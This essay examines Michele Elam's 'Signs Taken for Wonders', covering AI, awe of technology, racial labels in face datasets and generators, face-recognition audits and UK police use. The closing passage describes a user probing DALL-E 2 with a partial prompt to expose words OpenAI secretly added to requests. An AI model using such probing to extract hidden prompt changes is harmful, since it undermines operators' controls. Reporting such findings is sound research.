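# Michele Elam's "Signs Taken for Wonders: AI, Art and the Matter of Race"

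## The essay and its argument against awe of technology

Michele Elam's *Signs Taken for Wonders* is an essay on artificial intelligence, art and race. It appeared in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (volume 151, number 2), an issue on AI and society guest-edited by James Manyika. The Academy put the essay online on April 13, 2022, and posted a revised text on May 3 with small changes, such as correcting the surname of the artist Amelia Winger-Bearskin, which is reversed in the print text.

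Elam argues that AI carries on an old and narrow idea of the human being, in which race is used to measure progress. Products that rest on this idea treat race as a fixed trait of the body. This mistake is cultural and political, so no technical advance will correct it. Artists, especially artists of color, are among the people best placed to show alternatives.

Elam is a professor of English at Stanford University. When the essay appeared, she was also a faculty associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where she is now a senior fellow. Stanford HAI's page *Michele Elam* lists two books on race in American literature and culture, a companion to James Baldwin, and a current project called "Race Making in the Age of AI". So she approaches AI as a literary critic, reading machines, exhibitions and product menus much as she would read texts.

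She also has a personal reason to care what companies do with faces. In *Artful intelligence*, a Stanford profile, Anna Morrison writes that a photographer asked Elam, then an untenured assistant professor, to sign a waiver for her department's website pictures, and then sold the pictures to Getty Images. Two years later, her father-in-law saw a bus advertisement in Boston that presented her as a student who spoke no English. Someone had altered her skin tone to suit advertisers, and a marketing executive told her that a "racially ambiguous" look helps sell things.

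Two technologies matter for the essay, which predates ChatGPT: GPT-3 and facial recognition. GPT-3 was a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. OpenAI introduced it in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor (Raley and Rhee, 2023, *Critical AI*). Facial recognition software matched or sorted faces in photographs, and it made more mistakes on darker skin.

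### Adams, the dynamo and the world's fairs

Elam begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote more than a century before GPT-3. In his autobiography, Adams describes a gallery of forty-foot dynamos, machines that turn motion into electric current. They barely hummed, and he could see no connection between the steam that went in and the current that came out. He began to feel the machines as a moral force, much as he supposed the early Christians had felt the Cross. "Before the end," he wrote, "one began to pray to it." Elam reads this as awe in the sense used by the eighteenth-century philosopher Edmund Burke, in which terror and beauty together overwhelm a person. She compares it to the response to AI today, writing that "Adams's dynamo is our GPT-3".

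Elam makes clear that Adams admired science and was not against machines. He was troubled by the hold the dynamo took on people, himself included, and by what they stopped looking at as a result. His companion at the exhibition, the scientist Samuel Langley, ignored every exhibit that did not show a new application of force, including the entire art exhibit. This small scene is important to Elam because she sees in it technology replacing art and religion as the standard by which people judge human progress.

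At the 1893 Chicago fair, the organizers also set up "ethnic villages" with living inhabitants. Elam says that such displays ranked peoples on a scale of progress and clearly implied that some were more human than others. She argues that visitors learned what "advanced" meant from its contrast with the arts and with non-white peoples, so the fair's idea of progress depended partly on the people it called backward. She thinks that talk of "disruptive" technology still follows this pattern, since it presents each new product as a step forward and upward, and those who talk this way rarely ask who decided what counts as progress.

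Elam takes her title from the critic Homi Bhabha's 1985 essay "Signs Taken for Wonders." The wonder in Bhabha's essay is the English book in colonial India, which he calls an insignia of colonial authority. Elam draws the lesson that awe is never innocent, because when people treat reverence for a technology as natural, they stop asking about the political and economic interests behind it.

This is a fair use of half of Bhabha's argument. The other half concerns what happened to the book once Indians had it. He describes a meeting in a grove outside Delhi in May 1817 between an Indian catechist and a crowd who owned the Gospels in translation and would not believe that these were the book of meat-eating Europeans. In the passage Elam quotes, Bhabha also says that the book becomes wondrous as people repeat, translate and misread it. In his account, authority weakens through use. That would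 have helped Elam later on, because the artists she admires also put a powerful technology to uses its makers did not plan, but she does not draw the connection.

Elam writes that the dynamo that unsettled Adams powered the Chicago fair of 1893. But the chapter she quotes is about the Paris exposition of 1900, and the print version of her essay shows a picture of the Paris gallery near the passage. Adams went to both fairs and wrote about dynamos at both, so the mistake is easy to make. It remains in the May 3 revision, as does a remark that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, writing in 2003, echoed Adams "two hundred years later", though the gap was about one hundred years.

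Treating the two fairs as one weakens Elam's argument somewhat. In Paris, Black Americans mounted an exhibit of their own achievements, for which W. E. B. Du Bois and his students drew charts of Black life in Georgia. Elam mentions the exhibit and says that its makers meant it to counter stereotypes, but a few lines later she describes the exhibitions in general as "naturalizing rungs of humanness". It is hard to see how that description covers people who had come to dispute the rungs. She might answer, in a way that seems right and more interesting than what she wrote, that even Du Bois had to argue in terms of progress by showing how far Black Americans had risen.

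The bigger problem is the word "antecedences". Elam insists that these are historical continuities, not rhetorical analogies, and speaks of a "direct line" from Adams's worries to present debates. To support this, she would need to show which people, institutions or methods carried the idea from the fairgrounds to the designers of GPT-3, but she says very little about them.

Other scholars have made some of the same points. Raley and Rhee's survey of humanities research on AI cites work by Wendy Chun on the historical ties between eugenics and correlation, a statistical idea that machine learning uses heavily. Katz (2020), in *Artificial Whiteness*, a book that Elam relies on, reproduces a 1972 diagram of the dimensions of human variation by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. It has a "phylogenetic scale" with "Man" at the top and monkeys at the bottom, a column of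 cultures that runs from the U.S. through French to Chinese, and a column of individuals that runs from student through worker to hippie. Katz reads all three as rankings. The phylogenetic scale plainly is one, but the other columns may just be lists, whose order need not imply rank.

So the evidence of a connection is patchy and partly a matter of interpretation, and it does not amount to a direct line. Elam also passes over a difference between the two machines. Adams found the dynamo less human than some other symbols of energy, whereas GPT-3 impressed people because its sentences looked like theirs. It would have served her just as well to make the more modest claim that people in both periods took a working machine as evidence about which people and pursuits counted as advanced.

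### Katz's three forgeries

Elam takes her account of how the awe sustains itself from Yarden Katz, who did research around AI before he turned against the field. Katz describes three "epistemic forgeries", fictions about knowledge and human thought that help AI to work as an instrument of power. Elam quotes the first in the body of her essay and puts the other two in an endnote.

The first forgery is the claim that an AI system has a universal intelligence, independent of any social position. Katz calls this the "view from nowhere", a phrase he takes from the scholar Alison Adam. One of his examples is the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon. Adam pointed out that Newell and Simon tested their theory of general human problem solving on a few students at an American university, mostly young men and probably mostly white, who worked on logic puzzles. The program never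 became general, as acknowledged under the words "We Lied about the G" in a 1992 AI textbook.

Katz also ran his own test of Show and Tell, a Google system that wrote captions for photographs. He gave it a picture of a Palestinian man at a checkpoint, lifting his shirt to show Israeli soldiers that he was unarmed. The caption described people on a snow-covered slope. He also gave it a 1960 photograph of U.S. marshals escorting Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl, to a desegregated school, and the caption described a group of men standing next to each other. Katz argued that more captioned pictures would not help, because what matters in the photograph of Bridges is a particular history that no set of labels contains.

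As a prediction about AI, this has not held up well. Show and Tell learned from photographs with short captions, so its failure is little evidence about a model that has also been trained on a great deal of writing about school desegregation. A less striking detail in the same chapter has held up better. Google's researchers hired online workers to judge whether the captions were right, and the workers agreed only 65% of the time. The researchers averaged the scores. This is a very common practice, and it shows how a "view from nowhere" can be produced by combining the conflicting judgments of people in particular places into one score.

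The second forgery is the belief that AI has matched or overtaken human thought. When Katz wrote, AI's famous successes were in games. He noted that DeepMind's program for Atari games had the equivalent of about thirty-eight days of play, yet a person with two hours of practice could still beat it at games that required long-term planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had the rules built in and would probably have failed on a board of another size. Katz also counted expert forecasts as propaganda, including a survey in which AI researchers gave at least even odds that machines would reach overall human ability by 2040 to 2050.

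The third forgery is the idea that AI systems arrive at truth "on their own" and their makers only set the process going. Katz finds the same pattern in the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the market draws on more knowledge than any person could have and concluded that capitalists cannot rig it. If nobody controls the process, nobody has to answer for the result, and the owners of an AI system can make the same argument. Katz quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who imagined people sitting at the feet of a future program called "AlphaInfinity" and listening to it as an oracle. Strogatz's image resembles Adams's awe at the dynamo.

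Raley and Rhee describe a related moment in a documentary about AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, when the DeepMind team reacts with surprise to one of the program's moves and cannot explain it. Raley and Rhee call this "performative wonder". The engineers' puzzlement was probably real, but the criticism is understandable, because an audience that watches the engineers marvel will be slower to ask them for an explanation.

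### Can a machine discover something by itself?

Katz's second and third forgeries have held up poorly since 2020. The strongest case against them comes from mathematics and computer science, where the correctness of a result doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the machine.

3-SAT is a logic problem about formulas made of many clauses, each involving three true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* settings, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Better methods reduced the work, but it still grew exponentially, and many theorists assumed that no method could avoid this. They called this assumption the exponential time hypothesis and based many other results on it. In October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted it. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a proof verified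 by the proof checker Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title's notation means that the running time grows more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every positive constant *c*. By Anthropic's account, an internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input.

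None of Katz's objections to the game-playing programs applies to the 3-SAT theorem. 3-SAT is not a video game with a score to maximize, and there was no known human solution to copy, since many theorists had assumed that none could exist. Katz presented the whole idea of machines outdoing human thought as a fiction, but a machine has now done so on a central problem of theoretical computer science, although one theorem does not establish parity with human thought in general.

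Katz would reply that people built the model behind the third forgery and published what it found, which is true. But "on their own" covers two separate questions, and Katz wants a single answer to both. The first is where the idea came from. Here the model found the algorithm without help, and calling that a fiction is no longer tenable. The second is who owns the system, chooses its uses and answers for the consequences, and Katz is as right about this as he was in 2020.

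Elam's argument holds up better than Katz's because of her example, the dynamo. It worked, and Adams was right that it would change the world, but her argument doesn't require him to be wrong. Katz calls AI "nebulous and hollow", so every real achievement is awkward for him. Elam needs only the claim that people in awe of a technology neglect to ask who profits from it, which could be true whether the technology is a fraud or a marvel. If anything, it should worry us more with a marvel. Anthropic's algorithm came from an internal model, so the company's account of a discovery made without human input was also a report on the quality of its own work.

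Elam herself does not trace the financial interests behind the technology. The opening pages name GPT-3 but never mention OpenAI, the company that built it, which is an odd omission in an argument about hidden interests. Raley and Rhee provide the kind of concrete fact that Elam's argument about awe needs. They point out that OpenAI's training corpus was proprietary, and they describe this as an enclosure of the language commons, because the public produced the writing and a company restricted access to the collection.

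### Who painted it, and "Poetry Will Not Optimize"

Art differs from mathematics because no proof settles who made a picture. At Christie's 2025 auction of AI art, one picture was credited to Keke, an AI model, although human painters had executed it. The credit was not simply false, since the model may well have supplied the design, and many celebrated artists have left the brushwork to assistants. Still, whether an AI made something "on its own" matters more in a saleroom than in a complexity proof. The 3-SAT algorithm would be just as correct if a graduate student had found it. But part of what a buyer pays for in a painting by an AI is the story that an AI painted it, so Katz's third forgery still applies here.

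Elam had written about Christie's two years before in "Poetry Will Not Optimize," a short piece in Stanford HAI's *Generative AI* (2023), a collection of forecasts by Stanford faculty. The piece opens with the auction house's 2018 sale of *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, an AI-assisted picture, for a price she gives as $435,000. The sale set off a quarrel about what counts as art and who can make it. She thinks some of this did artists good, because it sent them back to basic questions. She is much more critical of companies' talk of "democratizing" creativity, which she suggests may serve as cover for rushing a product to the public before anyone has done the slow work of making it safe.

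Elam objects mainly to speed. Technology companies prize frictionlessness, the design aim that nothing should make a user pause or think, and Elam says that literature depends on those pauses. Her students pasted a passage of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* into Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, and it began changing Morrison's prose into standard English. This is thin evidence about AI and creativity, since Grammarly was built to correct writing. It is better evidence for her point about norms, because somebody had decided which English was correct and the software applied that decision even to a great novelist.

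The people who sell these tools often say the tools free artists from drudgery. Elam told Anna Morrison that this misunderstands artists, many of whom find the meaning of their work in the process. The gains also do not go to everyone. At a symposium that Elam helped to lead at Stanford in May 2023, the illustrator Steven Zapata described how hard it had become to find work when clients could use image generators such as DALL-E, which had been trained on his art without his consent or any payment to him.

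In 2023 Elam answered the question of whether generative AI can live up to the highest human achievements in the arts with "Maybe. Maybe not. Definitely not yet." In the same collection Christopher Manning, then director of Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that the models would not supply Toni Morrison's level of prose or her lived experience, but he expected "very competent prose". His prediction of competence has come true. In The Nation (2026), columnist Katha Pollitt described an informal test. She had asked ChatGPT in 2025 for a poem in her own style and received something like a greeting-card jingle. When she asked again in May 2026, she got wistful free verse. "Apparently it has been taking poetry workshops", she wrote. The test covers only two poems for one writer, and a poem can sound like workshop poetry without being good, but "not yet" was always the part of Elam's answer most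 likely to become outdated first.

A longer essay under nearly the same title, *Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?*, came out in *American Literature* in June 2023, in the special issue that Raley and Rhee introduced. Elam had announced an early version in a note to the *Daedalus* essay. Her case study is a text that GPT-3 generated from Maya Angelou's "Still I Rise", a 1978 poem whose speaker calls herself the dream and the hope of the slave. Critics had already complained that such programs produce form without meaning. Elam thinks they can do something worse and make meaning senseless, and she calls the cause "algorithmic ahistoricity". She had already written in *Daedalus* that the messy narratives and experiences that make up history become "static data points" in a training set. A program that predicts words treats Angelou's "rise", a response to slavery and what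 followed it, as a verb that tends to appear near certain other words.

The strength of this claim depends on what Elam means by ahistoricity. She could mean a fault in the writing that makes the imitation seem tone-deaf to a reader who knows the history. One can look for that fault in each new model, and it may well shrink, as the jingle in Pollitt's test did. Or she could mean that the process takes in testimony from a particular time and place as data and produces text with no time or place of its own, however well it reads. The title of her essay requires the second meaning, since she holds that poetry *will* not optimize, and not merely that GPT-3 was bad at it. But her example, a text by GPT-3, can support only the first meaning.

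## Elam's case that AI mistakes race for a fixed trait

Elam thinks AI treats race as data without a history, much as GPT-3 treated Angelou's "rise". She draws on Michael Omi and Howard Winant's sociological theory of racial formation, quoting their 1994 definition of it as "the sociohistorical process by which racial categories are created, inhabited, transformed, and destroyed".

Under this definition, race is neither a biological fact nor an illusion. Omi and Winant reject both views, according to SUNY Cortland's *Racial Formation*, a university summary of their book. People do differ in skin, hair and bone, but which differences count, and where one group ends and the next begins, has varied by time and place. It is also wrong to call race unreal, because banks have used the resulting categories to decide where to lend, and police have used them to decide whom to stop. Money is roughly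 similar, in that a banknote's value doesn't come from its paper, yet people still need money to pay the rent.

Elam describes race as "a negotiation of social ascription and personal affirmation". Other people place someone in a category, and that person accepts, adapts or refuses it. In a later essay, she gives the example of a white person asking to touch a Black person's hair. The request gives the hair a racial meaning.

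Elam does not number the steps of her argument about AI, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A person's race comes from how others classify them and how they see themselves, in a particular setting.
2. AI systems learn from training data, which needs fixed and separate labels.
3. Each label records an earlier decision by somebody to put a person in a category, but leaves out who decided and why.
4. Finer labels repeat that decision with more categories.
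5. So the problem is cultural and political, and no technical advance will solve it.

Few scholars of race would dispute Elam's starting point, but her claims that AI depends on fixed labels and that technology cannot solve the problem need checking.

### Ethnicity Estimate

Her first example is Ethnicity Estimate, a feature of the photo app Gradient that appeared in March 2020 and spread on social media, according to Know Your Meme. It estimates a person's ethnicity, in percentages, from a photograph of their face. When one of Elam's students, Edric Zeng, who is Korean and Chinese, tried it, the app estimated that he was 37% British, 32% Ecuadorian, 24% Serb and 7% Swede.

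All four categories are nationalities. A British citizen may have grandparents from Lagos or Lahore, and Ecuador has citizens of Indigenous, African and European descent, so neither nationality corresponds to a particular kind of face that the software could detect. The percentages are also confused, because a person cannot hold 24% of a nationality. Elam compares them to "blood quantum", the practice of measuring membership of a people by fractions of ancestry.

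The example is memorable because the answer is so wrong, but a wrong answer proves only that the app is inaccurate, and better software could fix that. Suppose the next version labeled Zeng half Korean and half Chinese. Elam's objection would still stand, since the app would still treat his ethnicity as a quantity measurable from his face. It would not account for who sees him as Korean, Chinese, Asian or American, or when that matters. A reader who only laughs at the screenshot may conclude that the company needs more Asian faces in its training data, which Elam wants to prevent.

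DNA tests illustrate Elam's point better than selfies do, because they measure ancestry much more accurately. TCU Magazine's *Are DNA Ancestry Tests Harmful?* describes a Canadian YouTuber named Assma whose results showed North African ancestry but none from the Middle East. "I'm not Arab!" she announced. The test may well have been right about her ancestors, but being Arab also depends on language, family and who counts whom as one of their own, which can't be measured from saliva.

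Elam also says that treating race as something written on the face recalls nineteenth-century phrenology, whose practitioners claimed to read character from the skull. The comparison seems too strong for Ethnicity Estimate, since ancestry does leave some traces in a face. It better fits the kind of app in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, which labelled the writer a "watchful, steady guardian" from one photo.

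### Generated Photos and the skin charts

Generated Photos sells pictures of people who do not exist. It advertised them as "worry-free" and "infinitely diverse", but when Elam looked, the menu for race had five entries: Asian, African American, Black, Latino, and European/white. These categories overlap, since African Americans are generally also Black and Latinos can be white or Black. "Asian" also has to cover more than half of humanity.

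Elam reads "worry-free" as an invitation not to think about race. Icons8, the design firm behind the service, mainly meant that buyers need not fear legal claims over privacy, personality rights or royalties. Elam also wrote in 2024 that such businesses had trained their systems on real people's images without consent. She gives no evidence for this, and Icons8's *Generated Photos* states that the firm shot all the training pictures itself, with signed releases, and took none from the internet. Her criticism of the menu still holds, because its five racial types are just as crude if the models consented.

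The firm's later products are a small test of her claim about finer labels. Generated Photos' *I think you're missing some age/ethnicity categories* explained to customers who could not find an ethnic group that each group required thousands of real photographs. In the meantime, they could change a face's skin tone or "add an epicanthus", a fold of the upper eyelid common in East Asia. Human Generator, a tool for making whole figures, has what Icons8 calls "over 115 ethnicities" and 15 skin shades. As Elam would expect, somebody still had to decide which peoples to list, which to merge and what each should look like, and the customer still picks an ethnicity from a menu.

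Elam uses the history of skin color charts to argue that recording skin color is not a safer alternative to recording race, even though an instrument can measure it. Anthropologists used the von Luschan scale, a set of numbered shades, to establish racial classifications in the first half of the twentieth century. The six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists still use, makes no explicit claim about race, but she thinks its language of "pigmentary phototype" is a euphemism.

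A table she reprints from the anthropologist Nina Jablonski, which matches the two scales, supports her case more than she notices. The three lightest types have names that refer to peoples ("Celtic", light-skinned European and dark-skinned European), while the three darkest are called only "olive", "brown" and "black". The divisions are also uneven, with seven von Luschan shades in each of the first five types and two in "black". The shades may be physical facts, but somebody chose where to divide them and what to call the groups.

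Those choices matter because of colorism, the privileging of lighter skin, which Elam traces to colonialism. A number on a chart leaves out this history. Some African American social institutions once used a "paper bag test" to decide admission by skin color. Elam also cites the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt's finding that police are more likely to think a suspect has a gun if they see that suspect as dark. Even within this history, light skin did not always mean the same thing. In an endnote, Elam reports an older belief that slaveholders treated lighter-skinned people better, along with the objection that work inside the house often meant greater exposure to sexual abuse.

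### How a judgment comes to look neutral

Alison Adam's idea of a "view from nowhere" explains why people rarely recognize such choices as choices. A worker glances at a photograph and types "Asian". The dataset stores the word beside the image, as if the camera had recorded it, and a product later offers the same word in a menu. By then nobody can tell who labeled the photograph or what other words the worker could have used.

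Research on face datasets suggests that this is common well beyond the two products Elam discusses. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) describes annotators assigning race from physical appearance, often using categories that researchers define loosely or not at all. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that the documentation for face datasets hardly ever explains how their makers chose the racial categories, which gives "a false impression of objectivity". UTKFace, a set of 20,000 images, sorts people into White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen compared that scheme to the racial classifications of apartheid South Africa, according to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020).

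### The 2024 revision

Elam changed her mind about the face generators two years later. In *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics*, published in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Elam (2024) writes that she had considered them "a form of AI eugenics" in the *Daedalus* essay. Neither the print text nor the revised web text of that essay uses the word "eugenics". Perhaps she was naming what she had implied by discussing phrenology and ranked peoples.

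Elam argues that eugenics ranked human beings, whereas the face generators suggest a "horizontal equality" of racial types. The menu puts Asian next to Latino, so the choice looks like a matter of taste. She says this hides everything that shapes the choice, such as colorism, sexism or the money a business hopes to make from one face instead of another. She considers this a subtler and more insidious form of discrimination.

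This describes the products better, but it weakens her comparison with the 1893 fair. If the generators do not rank anyone, they have inherited the fair's practice of sorting people into types but not its scale of progress.

Her best illustration is a story that Debra Lee, the former chair and CEO of BET Networks, told at a summit of Black women professionals in March 2024. A corporate board Lee served on invited a consultant from a large technology company to explain how AI could help with advertising. He showed that he could replace a model of one race with a model of another in seconds. He then said that if the company wanted to go "exotic", it could easily replace the white woman with a Black woman, and Lee objected on the spot.

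Elam says that the consultant treated racial difference like a change of clothes, just as the generators do. The story also shows why the equality is false, because the software could produce either woman with equal ease, but the consultant made one of them normal and the other exotic. A single anecdote about an unnamed company cannot show how often this happens.

### From two apps to AI at large

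Elam concedes that her examples may seem "minor examples of cultural ephemera", but she chose them partly because products that look harmless escape scrutiny. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that other AI systems work the same way. Research on how people label face datasets largely supports her argument. Language models are a harder case, which is awkward because the essay opens with GPT-3. They learn mostly from ordinary text in which nobody has labeled people by race.

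Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched three small open models for the units that respond to race. They found the information scattered among many units, which linked racial groups to countries, languages and surnames. Some units tied to Native Americans pointed to words such as "colonial", and one tied to Black patients pointed to "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". These associations are closer to a jumbled record of racial formation than to a fixed label, although the researchers' own search started from a short list of racial groups.

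The fixed labels came back when Hu and colleagues gave each model a line from a clinical note that hinted at a patient's language or country, and told it to choose one of three answers: White, Black or African American, or Asian. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers corrected about 80% of the errors they targeted in that model by altering the units most closely tied to explicit racial terms, but "corrected" meant only that the model's answer now matched the dataset's label. So Elam is wrong that AI needs fixed racial labels to learn, but people who use it can still demand such labels from it.

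Language models can also discriminate without a menu of categories. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models on texts that contained different names. Eighteen rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. With Asian names, 17 rated the person as more intelligent and 18 as less confident. Elam allows for this in her 2024 essay when she refers to categories that are "explicit or statistically inferred". But these results look more like the rankings in her 2022 essay than a horizontal equality of types.

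### Does "no technical solution" follow?

Elam's strongest claim is that no technological advance "in any near or far future" could solve the challenges of representing race in AI. Her premises support a narrower conclusion. If race is a social process, no label, however fine, can capture all of it, but finer labels can still help with other problems.

In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) asked of their training data, "How Asian is my Asian sample?" They scored how strongly each face belonged to four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), then used the scores to choose half the people to remove. The face-matching system trained on the remaining half had the same average accuracy as one trained on a random half, 91.75%, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 3.8 percentage points to about 1.3. Part of this came from lower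 accuracy on white faces, but accuracy on African faces rose from 90% to nearly 91%. Elam would rightly point out that the method still uses the same four types and that the scores came from a classifier trained on the old labels. Still, someone the system keeps failing to recognize may care more about the errors than about the theory of race behind them.

Some technical choices also address her criticism. Adobe says the ethnicity filter on its stock-photo service, Adobe Stock, relies on information in the models' release forms and does not use machine learning. The filter still has a fixed list of categories, but no software guesses a person's race from a face. This design change reflects a cultural judgment, and Elam's contrast between "cultural and political" and "technical" problems leaves little room for it. She is more careful at one point, where she says that categories cannot be purged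 of their makers' values "at least as currently developed". That qualification is hard to reconcile with what she says about the far future. Her argument would be easier to defend if she said that technology *alone* will not solve the problem.

Elam's own theory gives a reason to keep some labels. People who discriminate act on the race they think they see, so a record that observers took someone for Black captures ascription, which is half of Elam's definition of race. The record becomes misleading when the dataset keeps only the word "Black" and leaves out that it was the observers' judgment. Elam accepts some uses of racial categories, including the census, and in 2024 she proposed asking "What is the utility of race in any given context?" instead of "What race are you?" By that test, a label used to find out whether a system fails darker-skinned people is much easier to justify than a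 menu of faces for advertisers.

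## Three rival answers: better measurement, race-blind design and risk management

The best-known finding about face analysis, published four years before Elam's essay, relied on labels of this kind. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' programs that guess whether a face is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own set from 1,270 pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by sex and skin type. No program was wrong about more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

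People who want better measurement argue from results like this. A company that publishes one overall accuracy figure can truthfully say its product works well, and nobody can see whom it fails until somebody sorts the results by group. Publishing the audit's results also put pressure on the companies. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which Raji and Buolamwini found that the audited companies had updated their systems and substantially narrowed the gaps. They also tested Amazon, which the first audit had left out, and its program still misjudged about 31% of darker-skinned women, so general progress in the field probably doesn't explain the other companies' improvements.

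### The scale behind the audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces with the Fitzpatrick scale, whose language Elam considers a euphemism for race. But they shared part of her view, since they chose skin type because they thought racial and ethnic labels were too unstable, and they noted that the scale distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones. They grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker".

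The boundary between types III and IV is an awkward place to divide the scale. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, three people without medical training sorted faces by the same scale and agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two. Buolamwini and Gebru had a dermatologist settle their labels, and moving some faces across the boundary would not erase a gap of more than thirty points, though it might erase a gap of two or three.

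Elam could also ask why a machine should guess anyone's sex from a photograph. An audit of error rates cannot answer that question, and it may make the product look respectable once the rates are equal. Microsoft, one of the three companies, announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

Elam does accept the census, however, because officials use its racial categories to distribute resources and track civil rights violations. In an endnote, she supports this use provided everyone understands that the categories capture broad social trends, not inherent traits. She admits in her 2024 essay that the census form does little to explain this. Her students, seeing the form for the first time, think it is a place to express themselves or resist categories. Some write in "human" (Elam), which is an appealing answer but not one that civil rights lawyers can use.

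Another endnote in the *Daedalus* essay shows how trying to measure race can lead to lost data. The medical researcher Juan Banda combined patients' own reports of their race with other medical information to make algorithms fairer to minorities among older adults. By Elam's account, up to 20% of the data had to be discarded, partly because people identify with several races or change their answer over time and partly because of changes that come with aging. She does not say how much each cause contributed. If multiple or changing racial identification accounts for much of the loss, a project meant to improve fairness was discarding data from the people whom racial categories describe worst.

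### A threshold that British police raised and lowered

Face recognition software decides whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, found that the software's racial gaps were larger in false positives, where it matches two different people, than in false negatives, where it misses a true match. A dark photograph can cause a false negative, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. One possible cause is that the developers trained the software on too few people from a group. The gaps persisted in NIST's latest round of tests, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. NIST compares people by region of birth, so a woman born in Nairobi to Indian parents would count as East African. Elam dislikes a similar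 shortcut in Ethnicity Estimate, an app that presents the result as an answer, whereas NIST uses the shortcut to find errors.

Britain provides unusually detailed evidence of what such gaps mean in practice. Each month, police there run around 25,000 searches of about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble an unknown suspect, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores each possible match for similarity, and police can choose to see only matches that score above a threshold.

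The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. The testers looked for volunteers who were not in the database, so that any match was an error:

| Group | False matches at a threshold of 0.8 | True matches found at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
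| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The false match rate for Black women was 9.9% at 0.8, and there were no false matches at 0.9. A false match puts someone other than the suspect at risk, because that person's old custody photograph comes up in the search. The volunteers gave their own ethnicity, which Elam would presumably prefer to a stranger's guess. But the laboratory compared only the three largest groups, which left out the 24 volunteers who were "Mixed and Other", so a careful test again provided little information about people who fit the categories badly.

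Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had already tried to address the bias by ordering a higher match threshold after learning of the problem in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, heard about the bias only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

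The police position has some merit. Some of the lost matches were probably real, since pictures from street cameras are much worse than the volunteers' photographs. Forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. But the episode weakens the claim that better measurement will bring fairness. The measurement was good and the remedy reduced the bias, yet the people in charge decided that it lost too many matches.

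The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says can run with no significant difference between groups. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the system in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some of the remaining problems have little to do with algorithms. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story.

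Figures from South Wales support Elam even more strongly. Officers there can photograph someone with a phone and check the face against police databases. In 2025 they scanned 271 people, of whom 24% came from ethnic minorities, in an area where minorities make up about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026)). Elam is right about the cause here, because officers choose whom to scan and even a perfect algorithm would not change that figure. But her opponents are right about how the disparity came to light, since campaigners could discover it only because the police force records ethnicity.

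### How OpenAI diversified DALL-E 2

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 is a more direct test of Elam's claim that no technical advance can solve the problem of representing race. It came out in April 2022, the month her essay went online. When researchers asked it for a "CEO" or a "director", 97% of the people in its pictures looked white and male. On July 18 OpenAI announced a new technique to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population, and reported that users were now twelve times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

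*A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) explains that the technique was cruder than the announcement suggested, and argues that "OpenAI did not fix the model but the user." On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, entered the unfinished request "a sign that spells". Some of the resulting pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was secretly adding such words to some users' requests, and that in this case they had appeared on the sign.

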